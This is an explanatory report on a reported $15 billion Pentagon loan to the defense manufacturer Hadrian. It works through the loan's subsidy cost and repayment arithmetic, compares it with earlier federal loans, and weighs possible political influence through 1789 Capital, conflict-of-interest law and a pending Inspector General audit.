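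A loan commitment comes after the authority and the subsidy but before the money is paid out. When the office agreed in October 2026 to lend $150 million to the rocket company Stoke Space, the company still had to complete further steps before the deal could close, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026). Vulcan may still have been waiting for its money almost a year after the office announced its loan in November 2025. Follow the Grift's *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026), a page on a campaign-style website that tracks the Trump family's dealings, had found no report of any payment by then.

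### The loans so far

The table lists the office's main announced loans to companies.

| Borrower | Business | Amount | Status | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfspeed | Semiconductor materials | $1.5 billion | Conditional, October 2026 | Newsroom America |
| PDW | Drones | $820 million | Conditional | Dewey |
| Vulcan Elements | Rare-earth magnets | $620 million | Conditional, November 2025 | Follow the Grift |
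| Phoenix Tailings | Rare earths | $500 million | Announced | Dewey |
| Neros | Drones | $450 million | Conditional | Dewey |
| MP Materials | Rare earths | $150 million | OMB released a matching sum, July 2025 | Dewey; OMB |
| Stoke Space | Rockets | $150 million | Conditional, October 2026 | Newsroom America |
| LeoLabs | Space-tracking radar | $150 million | Conditional, November 2026 | Newsroom America |
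| ReElement | Rare-earth refining | $80 million | Conditional, later in doubt | ProPublica |

At least seven of these nine loans, which add up to $4.42 billion, were still conditional when announced. The office therefore has little experience with the later stages of a loan, such as checking on construction or dealing with a borrower that misses a payment.

The list is probably incomplete, because the Pentagon says it has agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals without announcing them. Such secret agreements may be lawful, since the duty to notify Congress begins only when the office has used a loan, and a conditional commitment may not count as using one. But they would make it harder to tell whether the office can afford the Hadrian loan, because two or three such deals could use up much of the remaining subsidy.

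The former official who complained that senior leaders treat the office as "a pot of money" also warned that a loan this big could damage the office's credibility with the new Congress, Raw Story reported. The office will need votes from both parties to renew its lending power, which runs out in October 2028. The official, who was anonymous, did not say in the published accounts which legal limit the leaders' deals exceed. The most likely candidates are the 80% rule and the questions about federal repayment.

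### Other large federal loans

ProPublica wrote that the loan would rank among the largest in US history, and a comparison with other agencies' loans supports this. At $15 billion it would not be the largest, because the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG a credit line of up to $85 billion in September 2008. That was an emergency measure during a financial crisis, so loans for building things are a fairer comparison.

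The closest precedents come from the Energy Department. In December 2024 it completed a loan of up to $9.63 billion to BlueOval SK, a joint venture between Ford and the South Korean battery maker SK On, to build three battery plants. A month later it completed a loan guarantee of up to $15 billion for Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, to improve its power network.

The government has backed a single company with this much money before, and it has lent billions for new factories. But Pacific Gas and Electric serves about 16 million people, and regulators let it charge them enough to cover its approved costs. BlueOval SK had two large industrial parent companies. Hadrian has no parent company and no customers who have to buy from it. Unless its partners share the debt, the Pentagon would be lending up to $15 billion to a company that had 700 employees in August.

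## Could the loan be repaid?

Hadrian could probably repay $15 billion if the Pentagon and its contractors kept a dozen factories busy for twenty years. It would need roughly $6 billion of sales a year, and most of that would probably come from the same government that made the loan. The Pentagon could therefore do a lot to ensure repayment, but repayment alone wouldn't prove that taxpayers got good value.

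Nobody has published an interest rate, a length or a repayment schedule for the loan, so the calculations here use illustrative assumptions.

### How the government prices a loan

Before the 1990s, the federal budget recorded loans on a cash basis. A $15 billion loan would have looked as expensive as a $15 billion grant in the year the government paid it out, with repayments counted as income later. House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* traces complaints about this to a 1967 presidential commission, which wanted the budget to reflect the subsidy over a loan's whole life so that Congress could compare loans with other kinds of help.

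Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress budgets only the credit subsidy. Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Treatment of Federal Credit (Direct Loans and Loan Guarantees)* quotes the legal definition, "the estimated long-term cost to the government", calculated as a net present value and leaving out administrative costs. In words, the subsidy is the amount lent minus today's value of everything the government expects to get back. In symbols:

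S = L − [C₁/(1 + r₁) + C₂/(1 + r₂)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + rₙ)ⁿ]

S is the subsidy and L is the amount lent. Each C is the money the government expects to receive in a given year, including interest, fees and anything it recovers after a default. Each r is the interest rate on a Treasury security that matures in the same year, as OMB's *Section 85 -- Federal Credit* (1999) explains. If S is negative, the government expects to make a profit.

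Suppose Hadrian has a 30% chance of defaulting, and the government would recover half the loan if it did. The expected loss is 15% of the loan (30% × 50%), or $2.25 billion on $15 billion, before interest and discounting. If the government recovered only a fifth, the expected loss would be 24%, or $3.6 billion.

Interest can cover part of the expected loss. If the Treasury borrows at 4% and Hadrian repays $15 billion in full at 5%, in 20 equal yearly payments, those payments are worth about $16.4 billion today. Assuming a 30% chance of a default that would leave the government with $7.5 billion in today's money, its expected receipts are $13.7 billion (70% of $16.4 billion plus 30% of $7.5 billion), and the subsidy falls to $1.3 billion. To break even, the government would have to charge about 6.3%, but the higher payments would also make a default more likely.

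Even $1.3 billion is more than the $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025 for all the loans in Hadrian's category. If the government recovered half after a default and earned nothing extra from interest, the loan's expected loss would stay within $1 billion only if the chance of default were below about 13%. Officials who want to approve the loan therefore have a reason to estimate that chance optimistically. OMB coordinates the estimates, which is a useful check, but it is part of the White House.

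Agencies also face little penalty for underestimating a loan's cost. They update their estimates as the loan ages, and if the cost rises, the law provides the extra money without another vote in Congress.

The expected loss of $2.25 billion is also an average, which is a poor guide to a single huge loan. In the simple example, the government would lose either nothing or $7.5 billion. An agency with thousands of small loans can expect the good and bad ones to balance out, but this loan would be more than three times as large as all the office's main announced loans to companies combined.

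Some economists argue that the official method understates the cost of risky loans because it discounts them at the Treasury's low rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* compares this method with "fair value" pricing, which uses the higher rates private investors would demand for the same risk. If investors wanted 6% instead of 4% in the example, and the recovery after a default stayed the same, the cost would rise from $1.3 billion to about $3.1 billion. The official figure still determines whether the office can afford the loan.

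### The annual payments

The standard formula for equal yearly payments is P = L × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ], where P is the yearly payment, L is the amount borrowed, r is the annual interest rate and n is the number of payments. If Hadrian borrowed the full $15 billion at 5% over 20 years, it would pay about $1.2 billion a year, including $750 million in interest in the first year.

Hadrian would have trouble making the first few payments because the factories would not yet exist. Even in an existing building, the Alabama plant needs 18 to 24 months to reach its full production rate. The company would therefore probably ask for a payment holiday, during which it would pay nothing and the interest would add to the debt.

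| Interest rate | 20 yearly payments, starting in year one | Nothing for five years, then 15 yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.01 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 5% | $1.20 billion | $1.84 billion |
| 7% | $1.42 billion | $2.31 billion |

At 5% interest, a five-year payment holiday raises the later annual payments by more than half, because the debt grows to $19.1 billion and Hadrian has less time to pay it off. The Office of Strategic Capital has allowed a longer holiday. Its loan to the venture fund Mare Liberum charges interest that the fund doesn't have to pay for 10 years, according to Fortune. That makes sense for a fund that has to wait for its startups to grow. With a 10-year holiday at 5%, Hadrian would owe $24.4 billion and would have to pay about $3.2 billion a year to clear the debt over the following ten years.

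To pay $1.2 billion a year, Hadrian has to earn that much after paying for metal, wages and its other running costs. If it kept 20 cents of each dollar of sales, it would need $6 billion of sales a year, or $500 million from each of the dozen factories. If it kept 10 cents, it would need $12 billion. With the five-year holiday and the 20-cent margin, it would need $9.2 billion. Lenders usually want earnings to exceed the payment. If the Pentagon required earnings of 1.3 times the payment, Hadrian would need $7.8 billion of sales at the 20-cent margin without the holiday, instead of $6 billion. These figures ignore taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so they are on the low side.

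Demand is large enough in principle, since the Pentagon spends well over $150 billion a year on weapons and equipment. But Hadrian mostly makes parts, and a part is only a small share of a weapon's price. A PAC-3 MSE interceptor costs about $4 million, so Lockheed's planned 2,000 a year would bring in about $8 billion a year. If Hadrian made a tenth of each missile by value, which is only a guess, it would earn $800 million a year. It would need seven or eight programs of that size to reach $6 billion.

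Hadrian's existing contracts would not cover the loan payments. The Navy's entire commitment of up to $900 million is less than one annual payment, and it pays for setting up production. Finished drones or munitions would bring in more per unit than parts do, but Hadrian has little record of making them.

### The Pentagon as lender and customer

ProPublica reported that former Defense Department officials worried Hadrian would repay the loan with money from the Pentagon's own purchases. The company and the government would then depend on each other.

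The Pentagon's influence over both Hadrian's sales and its prices would be a problem, although repaying a loan from sales is not improper in itself. The Intellectualist points out that the Pentagon might have to compare Hadrian's bids with competitors' bids while having a financial interest in Hadrian's success.

Suppose Hadrian offers to make a batch of parts for $150 million and a rival offers to make them for $100 million. The Pentagon should normally choose the rival. But if losing the contract made Hadrian one percentage point more likely to default, and the government would lose half of the $15 billion in a default, the expected loss on the loan would rise by $75 million. By this calculation, the government would save $25 million by choosing Hadrian's more expensive bid. Rivals could anticipate this, and some might decide not to bid or not to expand their own factories.

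Procurement rules offer some protection against favoritism toward Hadrian. Contracting officers are supposed to judge bids on criteria announced in advance, and losing bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But officials also decide what to buy, how to divide up the work and whether to hold a competition at all, and rivals would find those decisions much harder to challenge. Hadrian would also sell many of its parts to companies like Lockheed, and the Pentagon could encourage those companies to buy from Hadrian without awarding Hadrian a contract itself.

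The Pentagon would also have reason to avoid admitting that the loan had failed. If Hadrian missed a payment, the Pentagon could declare a default, report a loss of several billion dollars to Congress, and risk interrupting the supply of missile parts. It could instead postpone the payment and give Hadrian more work at higher prices. That would look cheaper that year, and officials could sincerely defend it as necessary for national security. But if the Pentagon paid an extra $500 million a year for ten years, taxpayers would have spent $5 billion to save the loan, and the loan's accounts might show no loss.

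Hadrian's supporters reasonably reply that ordinary lenders look for this kind of customer. Banks lend to power plants because a utility has signed a long contract to buy the electricity. The US government is about as reliable a payer as a company can find, and a factory with guaranteed orders is a safer borrower than one that still has to find customers.

The Pentagon has also combined these roles before, becoming a shareholder, lender and customer of the rare-earth company MP Materials through a 2025 deal. Mason, Sainz and colleagues, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, write that the deal included $400 million for preferred stock, a $150 million loan at a favorable rate and a minimum price for ten years. The minimum is $110 per kilogram for the main product, and the deal also includes purchase commitments, according to the company's announcement in Magnetics Magazine.

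This reply is right about the risk of default but leaves out the hidden cost. A bank that lends to a power plant doesn't also pay the electricity bill, so it gains nothing if the utility overpays, and the utility has its own reasons to bargain. At MP Materials, the price support is at least written down, so Congress can work out what it costs. Support for Hadrian could be spread across hundreds of separate contracts for parts, which would make its cost harder to work out.

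It is also unclear whether Hadrian has the firm demand that supporters describe. Neither the company nor the Pentagon has announced long-term orders for the output of the dozen factories. A 20-year loan would outlast several presidents and many weapons programs, but Congress usually funds weapons one year at a time. The government can also normally cancel a contract for its own convenience if it pays the supplier for work already done.

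Commercial customers would help more than almost anything else, because they would pay only what the parts were worth to them. Dewey writes that the dual-use mandate exists partly to keep borrowers from relying too much on government contracts. If a third of the $6 billion came from airlines, carmakers and other commercial buyers, Hadrian would still need $4 billion a year from defense, but the Pentagon could compare the prices it pays with market prices.

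### Protections a lender can demand

The guidance that worried the former officials is probably Circular A-129, OMB's general policy for federal loans. It tells agencies to check that applicants can repay and make sure business owners have substantial money of their own at risk. Loans should be shorter than the useful life of whatever they pay for, and other creditors should not have a claim ahead of the government's. Much of the circular uses the word "should," which leaves agencies some discretion.

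The rule about useful life could raise the annual payment. A building may last 40 years, but heavily used machine tools may need replacing after 10 or 15. If the office lent for 15 years instead of 20, the annual payment at 5% interest would rise from $1.2 billion to more than $1.4 billion.

**Collateral** is property that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. Hadrian's machine tools are decent collateral because other manufacturers can use them. Fixtures built for one missile part are worth little to other buyers, and the price of used machines would fall if the government tried to sell twelve factories' worth at once. The Pentagon might also be unwilling to sell a factory it needed. Expecting to recover half of the loan could therefore be optimistic.

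Seniority determines which lender is paid first. If Hadrian's private lenders have first claim on the machines, the government's claim is worth less than it appears from the list of assets.

**Staged payments** limit how much the government can lose before it notices a problem. If the office lent $3.75 billion for three factories and they failed, it would lose about $1.9 billion at a 50% recovery, compared with $7.5 billion if it had already lent the full $15 billion. Each payment should depend on deliveries and costs, because a test based only on finished buildings would reward Hadrian for spending the money.

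When private money matches a loan, other investors have their own cash in the project and a reason to check it carefully. Vulcan Elements had raised more than $550 million in private capital when it got its $620 million commitment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vulcan Elements gets Trump administration backing in $1.4 billion deal*. At the same ratio, Hadrian would need about $13 billion of private capital for a $15 billion loan. It has raised about $2 billion, and it needs some of that for the Navy's plants.

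A **guarantee** is a promise by someone else to pay if the borrower can't. Hadrian has no parent company to give one, but a large partner in the consortium could. The members could also agree that each would be liable for the whole debt. When the office announced its joint deal with Vulcan and ReElement, it offered each company a separate loan, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment*. If the office did the same with Hadrian's consortium, Hadrian would owe less, but a strong partner wouldn't necessarily have to repay a weak one's loan.

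**Warrants**, by contrast, pay off only if the company does well. If the government held warrants to buy 10% of Hadrian at August's valuation of $7.87 billion, and the company then doubled in value, the warrants would be worth about $790 million, or roughly a third of the $2.25 billion expected loss. They would be worth nothing if Hadrian collapsed, so they compensate the government for taking the risk but don't reduce it.

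The office has favored some of these in its earlier deals. Most of its loans were conditional when announced, and private capital accompanies several, including the one to Phoenix Tailings, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Signs $500 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*. The Pentagon was to get warrants in Vulcan and ReElement, and its wider agreement with MP Materials also included them, according to the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. The office doesn't appear to have published any collateral, seniority or guarantee terms for these deals, although the loan agreements may well include them.

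Warrants may be the hardest of these to get now. Mueller reported that Congress made its view of the office's equity powers known by declining to pass proposals on the subject. But the administration hasn't given up on government stakes. *‘This pushes the boundaries’* (Mueller, 2026) describes a legal opinion that sets out the administration's rationale for stakes in more than half a dozen companies, and Dewey links to a report that the Pentagon took a stake in Neros along with its $450 million loan to the company. The Pentagon might therefore seek warrants in Hadrian, at the risk of a fight with the new Congress.

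### One federal loan that failed and one that a company repaid

The Energy Department backed two young California manufacturers, Solyndra and Tesla, within a few months of each other. Their loans were far smaller than the one reported for Hadrian, but the reasons for their outcomes still help in judging whether Hadrian could repay.

Solyndra made tube-shaped solar panels. In September 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan from a Treasury bank for a large automated factory. Solyndra built the factory and drew about $528 million of the loan. Its panels used no silicon, which was an advantage while silicon was expensive. Then the price of silicon collapsed, Chinese manufacturers expanded, and ordinary panels became much cheaper than Solyndra's. In early 2011 the department let private investors put in another $75 million that would be repaid before the government's loan.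 The company went bankrupt that September, and taxpayers recovered very little.

The department's inspector general later concluded that Solyndra had given misleading information about its sales contracts. A lender to Hadrian should read the company's actual customer contracts and find out how easily customers could cancel or renegotiate them.

Tesla got a $465 million direct loan in January 2010 to develop its Model S sedan and build it in California. The car sold well, and in early 2013 the company reported its first quarterly profit. Its share price rose sharply, it raised about $1 billion from investors, and in May 2013 it used part of that money to repay the loan with interest, nine years early. Taxpayers missed most of the gain in Tesla's value because the early repayment caused the government's warrants to lapse. The warrants covered about three million Tesla shares and would have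 been worth roughly $250 million at that month's price.

Hadrian's machines can make many different products, which gives it an advantage over Solyndra. If demand for one missile falls, Hadrian can make parts for another after some retooling. But cheaper competitors could still hurt it, much as they hurt Solyndra. Other manufacturers can buy automation software too, and some may eventually make the same parts for less. The Pentagon could protect Hadrian by continuing to pay its prices, but then the weapons budget would bear the loss instead of the loan.

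Hadrian would find it much harder than Tesla did to repay its loan by selling a stake in itself. When Tesla repaid its federal loan, investors valued the company at about $10 billion, more than twenty times the loan, so it could clear the debt by selling a small stake. Hadrian's reported loan is almost twice the company's value. To match Tesla's ratio, Hadrian would need a valuation of more than $300 billion. Otherwise it would have to repay the loan out of what it earns from making parts over twenty years.

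## Did political connections play a part?

No known report shows that Donald Trump Jr. or 1789 Capital influenced the Pentagon's talks with Hadrian. It is still reasonable to suspect that they did, mainly because a White House adviser reportedly asked the same Pentagon office to lend to Vulcan Elements, another company that 1789 had backed. It is also unclear when the Hadrian talks began and who took part in them.

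### What 1789 Capital stands to gain

1789 Capital was founded in 2022 and is based in Palm Beach, Florida. Its founder is Omeed Malik, according to NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* (2026). In a statement quoted by Kimmins, the firm says it invests in American companies that are "rebuilding domestic industrial capacity and reducing dependence on China". Its lawyers say this strategy predates the Trump administration, according to Swenson's Associated Press report, *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (2026).

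Trump Jr. says that the timing of his hiring, days after his father's election victory, was a coincidence and that he had already worked with Malik for years. Investigators for congressional Democrats who suspect wrongdoing say the firm's managed assets have since grown from $150 million to $3 billion. 1789's lawyer told NPR that the investigators' account contains basic factual errors, but NPR's report does not list them.

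Growth like this can enrich a venture firm's partners even before any investment pays off. Venture firms commonly charge investors about 2% of a fund's size each year and keep about 20% of its profits. The terms at 1789 are not public, but a 2% fee would have risen from $3 million to $60 million a year.

The share of profits gives the partners an interest in Hadrian's success. Suppose 1789 put $100 million into Hadrian in August 2026. At a valuation of $7.87 billion, that would buy about 1.3% of the company. If Hadrian then doubled in value, the fund would gain $100 million and the partners would divide about $20 million. Trump Jr.'s portion would depend on his agreement with the firm and on any of his own money in the fund.

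Hadrian would owe whatever it borrowed, so the loan would benefit shareholders indirectly rather than raise the company's value by $15 billion. Hadrian would save up to $150 million a year in interest for each percentage point by which the government's rate was lower than a private lender's. Investors might also pay more for the shares if they took the loan as a sign that large contracts would follow.

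The size of 1789's stake is undisclosed, but all the investors in the August round together bought roughly 17% of Hadrian, so 1789's purchase in that round must have been smaller than that. It was probably much smaller, since Evertiq lists six other firms as leaders of the round. The shares that 1789 bought in July 2025 have probably already risen a lot without any loan. If 1789 paid no more for them than investors paid in January 2026, their value had roughly quadrupled by August.

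### What happened when

The table puts the known events in order.

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 election | Power gives tens of thousands of dollars to Trump-aligned groups | NPR |
| November 2024 | Trump Jr. joins 1789 | Swenson |
| July 2025 | 1789 first invests in Hadrian | NPR |
| March 2026 | Hadrian wins Navy and Army contracts worth nearly $1 billion | Swenson |
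| July 2026 | Power gives nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups | Raw Story |
| August 2026 | 1789 invests again | Kimmins |
| 24 November 2026 | The loan talks become public | Faisal |

The most important missing date is when the loan talks began. Erfan writes that the Pentagon's documents about the loan cite Hadrian's August funding round, so they must date from August or later, but the talks could have begun months earlier. If the talks began in the spring, Hadrian was already seeking the loan when Power made his July donations and when 1789 bought more shares.

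Representative Jamie Raskin's account may make the March contracts look more suspicious than they were. He wrote that they were Hadrian's first federal contracts and came after 1789's investment. His investigators add that in 2024 the company had one factory and no history of fulfilling government contracts. Hadrian may not have contracted directly with the government before, but it was already making parts for defense and aerospace companies. Still, $900 million is a very large first order from the Navy, and it would be worth knowing which other manufacturers the Navy considered.

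The figure for Power's July donations comes from ProPublica's reading of campaign filings. Raw Story and Erfan repeat that figure, so they don't separately confirm it, and neither names the groups that received the money. Anyone can search the Federal Election Commission's records for the individual payments. The recipients matter because a donation to a committee close to the president would be more relevant to the loan than one to a group supporting candidates for Congress.

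The donations were probably legal. Federal law bars government contractors from giving to federal candidates, parties and political committees, and Hadrian was a contractor by July. But the ban applies only to the company's money, so its executives can still give their own.

Power also had ordinary reasons to give much more in 2026 than before. His shares had become far more valuable, and the midterm elections were four months away. An executive whose company depends on federal spending has a motive to please the governing party, but so do many others in the defense industry. The donations are also separate from Trump Jr.'s stake, and either could have helped Hadrian even if the other played no part.

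### Why the order of events proves little

An investor who correctly predicts government spending will often buy shares shortly before federal contracts arrive. 1789 Capital says it looks for companies that reduce dependence on China, and the administration wants to fund the same kind. Trump Jr. has said that the firm's analysts look for industries with obvious national security needs and few capable suppliers. Many companies that fit this description will be candidates for Pentagon money whoever owns them.

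Hadrian's own progress could also explain both the investments and the contracts. A company that opens new factories and attracts good engineers becomes more appealing to both investors and the Navy. Hadrian was also planning very large factories before 1789 Capital invested.

A list of 1789 Capital's companies that received federal help can also make them look suspicious if it leaves out the companies that didn't. If the firm owned stakes in 40 companies, in industries where a quarter of all companies receive some federal help, about ten of them would get help without any favoritism.

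A January 2026 letter from Democratic senators to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reports that companies in 1789's portfolio won more than $70 million in federal contracts between April and November 2025. One of the four defense awards it lists is $45 million to Cerebras, which makes AI chips, but the headline the senators cite for that award names a second company, Ranovus, as a joint winner. The letter gives no figure for similar companies without 1789's backing, so it can't show whether that backing helped. The Office of Strategic Capital could make that comparison from its own records by checking whether applicants with money from 1789 got loans more often, faster or on better terms than similar applicants without it.

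Hadrian's mainstream backers, such as JPMorganChase, are better evidence in its favor. 1789 was not the only investor that thought the company had a future, which makes it less likely that Hadrian is a weak company surviving on its connections. But these investments don't explain much about how the Pentagon came to consider the loan, and some investors may have seen a well-connected shareholder as an advantage.

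One remark by Trump Jr. complicates the innocent explanation. The senators quote him as saying that 1789 understands what the administration wants to do because "we helped craft some of that messaging". He may only have meant that he knew his father's campaign promises well, which would be legal and unsurprising. It would be more serious if he knew about particular spending decisions before the public did.

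### The loan to Vulcan Elements

The case for suspicion rests mostly on the loan to Vulcan Elements, the magnet maker. A Harvard Business School student launched the company in 2023. It won some small defense contracts, beginning under the Biden administration, and opened its first plant in March 2025. At about that time, its total funding was less than $10 million, according to ProPublica.

In August 2025 Vulcan announced $65 million in new investment, some of it from 1789. In September or October, staff at the Office of Strategic Capital learned that the White House wanted the office to lend to Vulcan. The request came from Peter Navarro, the president's adviser on trade and manufacturing. An official told ProPublica that the office was considering dozens of companies at the time and that Vulcan's was the only deal a top aide to the president had initiated.

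The office usually vets companies for many months. For Vulcan, staff worked late nights and finished in a matter of weeks, because their superiors had told them it was a White House priority. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced the $620 million loan. Vulcan had fewer than 50 employees, so the loan came to more than $12 million for each of them. (The reported loan to Hadrian would be about $21 million for each person it employed in August.)

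Estimates of Vulcan's value rose from around $200 million when 1789 first invested to around $2 billion after the announcement. 1789's shares probably rose less than tenfold, because part of the increase was new money. If the $2 billion includes the roughly $550 million that Vulcan raised privately, and all of that money bought new shares, the earlier shares became about seven times as valuable in a few months. The government's commitment was very likely a large part of the reason.

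Navarro and Trump Jr. are close friends. Trump Jr. visited Navarro in prison, where Navarro was serving a sentence for defying a congressional subpoena, and Navarro dedicated a book to Trump Jr. and a few others. Trump Jr. hosted Navarro on his streaming show about a week before the announcement, not long after Navarro's request reached Pentagon staff. They talked about rare earths but did not mention Vulcan.

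The evidence that Navarro made the request is fairly strong. ProPublica had Defense Department records and interviews, and its reporter, Robert Faturechi, called the records "quite explicit" in an NPR interview, KBIA's *White House asked Pentagon to loan money to a company* (2026). He would not describe them further, and the officials who spoke to him did so anonymously. In the part of its statement that ProPublica published, the White House praised Navarro's work on minerals but did not deny that he had made the request.

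There is much less evidence about his motive. Navarro has warned for years about China's control of rare earths, and China restricted exports of some of them in 2025, so he had a good policy reason to want an American magnet maker to grow quickly. That doesn't explain why he singled out Vulcan, but he may have known the company better than its competitors or thought it was the most promising. It is also unclear whether he ordered the office to make the loan or only recommended it.

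Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told ProPublica that a president's aides should not intervene in an agency's lending, especially when the president's family could benefit. His rule makes sense even if Navarro's motives were good, because staff who hear that the White House wants a deal within weeks will find it harder to report that the company is a bad risk.

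### How Hadrian's case compares

| Element | Vulcan Elements | Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 invested first | Yes, about three months before the loan announcement | Yes, 16 months before the talks became public, and again in August 2026 |
| A White House adviser asked for the loan | Yes, according to ProPublica | Not reported |
| Superiors told staff to hurry | Yes, according to ProPublica | Not reported |
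| Loan compared with the company's value | About three times | About twice, if the amount is $15 billion |
| Valuation rose after the government's commitment | Yes, about tenfold | The government has made no commitment |

The two cases share an investor, a lender and a very large loan for the size of the company. The Vulcan loan looked like favoritism because the White House requested it and the review was rushed. Nobody has reported either of these for Hadrian. A White House official says that Hadrian itself approached the Pentagon, and staff have had time to write down their doubts about the company's hiring. Both points suggest a more ordinary process so far, but the talks are at an early stage and senior officials could still apply pressure.

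The Vulcan case is still a reason to be more suspicious about Hadrian. If ProPublica's account is right, the White House intervened for a company with a Trump connection, and the office sped up its work in response. Navarro's job also covers manufacturing, so a plan for a dozen factories would fall within his area. It is hard to estimate how much the case raises the odds of political influence, because the public knows how the process began for so few of the office's loans. ProPublica also names Korea Zinc and MP Materials as companies the office has selected, without tying either to the Trump family, so a company evidently doesn't need that connection to get funding.

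ProPublica's sources said the office was also reviewing a possible loan to Unusual Machines, a Florida maker of drone parts with a more direct tie to Trump Jr. He sits on its advisory board and owns shares worth millions of dollars. If both that loan and Hadrian's went through, it would be harder to believe that his ties to the two companies were a coincidence, especially if the office had turned away other drone companies with similar products.

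Political connections can also influence officials without anyone asking for a favor. The senators' letter cites reports that Trump Jr. helped screen candidates for top Pentagon jobs after the 2024 election and looked for people who wanted to spend more on drones. Officials who owe their jobs partly to him might favor his companies, and others might assume that a loan to Hadrian would please the president. No one he screened has been reported to be working on the loan, but this kind of influence would leave few records, so an absence of emails would not rule it out.

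### What the denials cover

Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, says his client played no role in the government's consideration of Hadrian for any contract and has no involvement in the company's operations. 1789 says it does not get involved in the government contracts its companies seek. Both statements are clear enough that documents or witnesses could disprove them, and Democrats will soon have the power to demand such evidence. Lying would therefore be risky, so the denials deserve some weight.

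Trump Jr. also defended himself in person at an Axios event in November. He said he understood why people were concerned but that they were wrong, and that he had been an investor for decades. He said he tells foreign investors that he has nothing to do with the government, and that he probably hadn't spoken to his father in three weeks. He also argued that if he did what his critics allege, it would quickly become public. That last argument is weak, since Navarro's request for Vulcan stayed out of public view for months and came out only because officials spoke to a reporter.

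As Trump Jr. pointed out, a president's adult children can't reasonably be expected to stop working. But he could have invested in companies that don't need federal money, or 1789 could publish its stakes and promise that the companies it backs won't seek loans from his father's administration. The firm would lose some good investments that way, and its partners might reasonably think that is too much to ask.

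When reporters asked whether the White House, Trump Jr. or 1789 had lobbied for the loan, the Pentagon gave a broader denial, replying that "outside affiliations, investors, or political connections play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions. It did not say whether anyone had lobbied. The Pentagon had given ProPublica the same sentence about the Vulcan deal, which the evidence suggested had started with a White House request. The statement may be true, but it adds little to what the public knows about Hadrian.

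The denials could also be partly true. In Vulcan's case, Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said he had not discussed the company with Navarro and did not know how the deal came together. 1789 said it learned of the loan when the public did. Both statements are consistent with Navarro having made the request on his own. Something similar could happen with Hadrian, in which case Trump Jr. and 1789 would be telling the truth but the Pentagon's statement would still be wrong.

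### What conflict-of-interest law forbids

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work personally and substantially on a matter, such as a loan, in which they know they have a financial interest. The law also counts the interests of certain others, including the official's spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employer. A Pentagon official who owned Hadrian shares would therefore have to sell them or get a waiver before helping to decide on its loan.

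Section 208 does not cover Trump Jr.'s stake. It applies to stakes held by an official's minor children but not adult children, and he is 48. He also holds no government job, so the law imposes no duties on him. Congress exempted the president and vice president from section 208, so it would not apply to the president even if his son were a minor.

This explains a gap in the Pentagon's answer to the senators who asked about Vulcan. According to ProPublica, the department described how it handles conflicts arising from its employees' investments but did not address the president's family or how it had chosen Vulcan. The Pentagon could follow the conflict-of-interest statute and still have no procedure for the senators' concern.

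The executive branch's ethics regulations go further than the statute. They forbid officials to use their positions for the private gain of friends or relatives of any age, though this rule does not apply to the president. An adviser who pushed for a loan to enrich a friend would break the rule. But the adviser could say the purpose was to get magnets or missile parts, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. The usual penalty is discipline by the official's employer, so the White House would have to punish one of its own advisers for helping the president's son.

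It would be a crime for a company to offer an official something of value in return for a loan, or for the official to accept it, even if the benefit went to someone else, such as a relative. Prosecutors would have to prove a corrupt exchange. A sale of shares to 1789 at the price other investors paid would be weak evidence of one, but a secret discount in return for help with the loan would be much stronger. No published account describes such a discount or exchange. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity would also make it very hard to prosecute a president over an official decision.

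Raskin is also investigating whether Trump Jr. used inside information. The August investment is the most relevant because the loan talks may already have begun by then. Hadrian could properly have told the investors in that round, including 1789, that it was seeking a federal loan, since companies normally describe their plans to people about to buy their shares. But if a government official had privately told Trump Jr. that the Pentagon was likely to approve the loan, the official could have broken the rules on confidential information, and Trump Jr. might have broken securities law by investing because of it.

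## What the audit and Congress can find out

The Pentagon's Inspector General and several Democrats in Congress are already looking into awards to companies tied to the president's sons. Their inquiries could show how the Hadrian loan came about, but can't block it. Congress could do that, most easily by refusing to fund it, though the Pentagon might sign the loan before Democrats take control in January.

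### The Inspector General's audit

On 20 November 2026, four days before ProPublica's article, the Pentagon's Inspector General announced an audit of how the department issues awards (project D2027-D000AH-0030.000). According to the memo, which Dewey quotes, the auditors will check whether the process followed the law, "specifically controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information". Both kinds of control are relevant to Hadrian because of the suspicions about political connections and inside information.

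The auditors will choose a sample of awards from every military service and one Pentagon agency, giving priority to large awards. The sample will include contracts, loans, equity investments and "other transactions", agreements exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. The memo lists rare earths, drones, "super intelligence" and rocketry as examples of industries to cover. The Office of Strategic Capital has promised loans to companies in at least three of these industries, so the auditors will probably examine its work.

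Democrats' requests had been more pointed than the audit. In May, Representative Robert Garcia complained to the Inspector General, Platte Moring, about a contract for a drone company. His letter, published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), said the president's sons had chosen to invest in the company just weeks earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Garcia and three senators wrote again in August, citing a Washington Post finding that 15 companies with investment from the sons had received $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks* (2026) presents the audit as a response to these complaints, but the audit's stated objective concerns the Pentagon's procedures. The auditors could therefore find weak controls without deciding whether anyone had favored a particular company.

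The passages that Dewey quotes do not name Hadrian or any other company. The public memo is a redacted version, so this means little.

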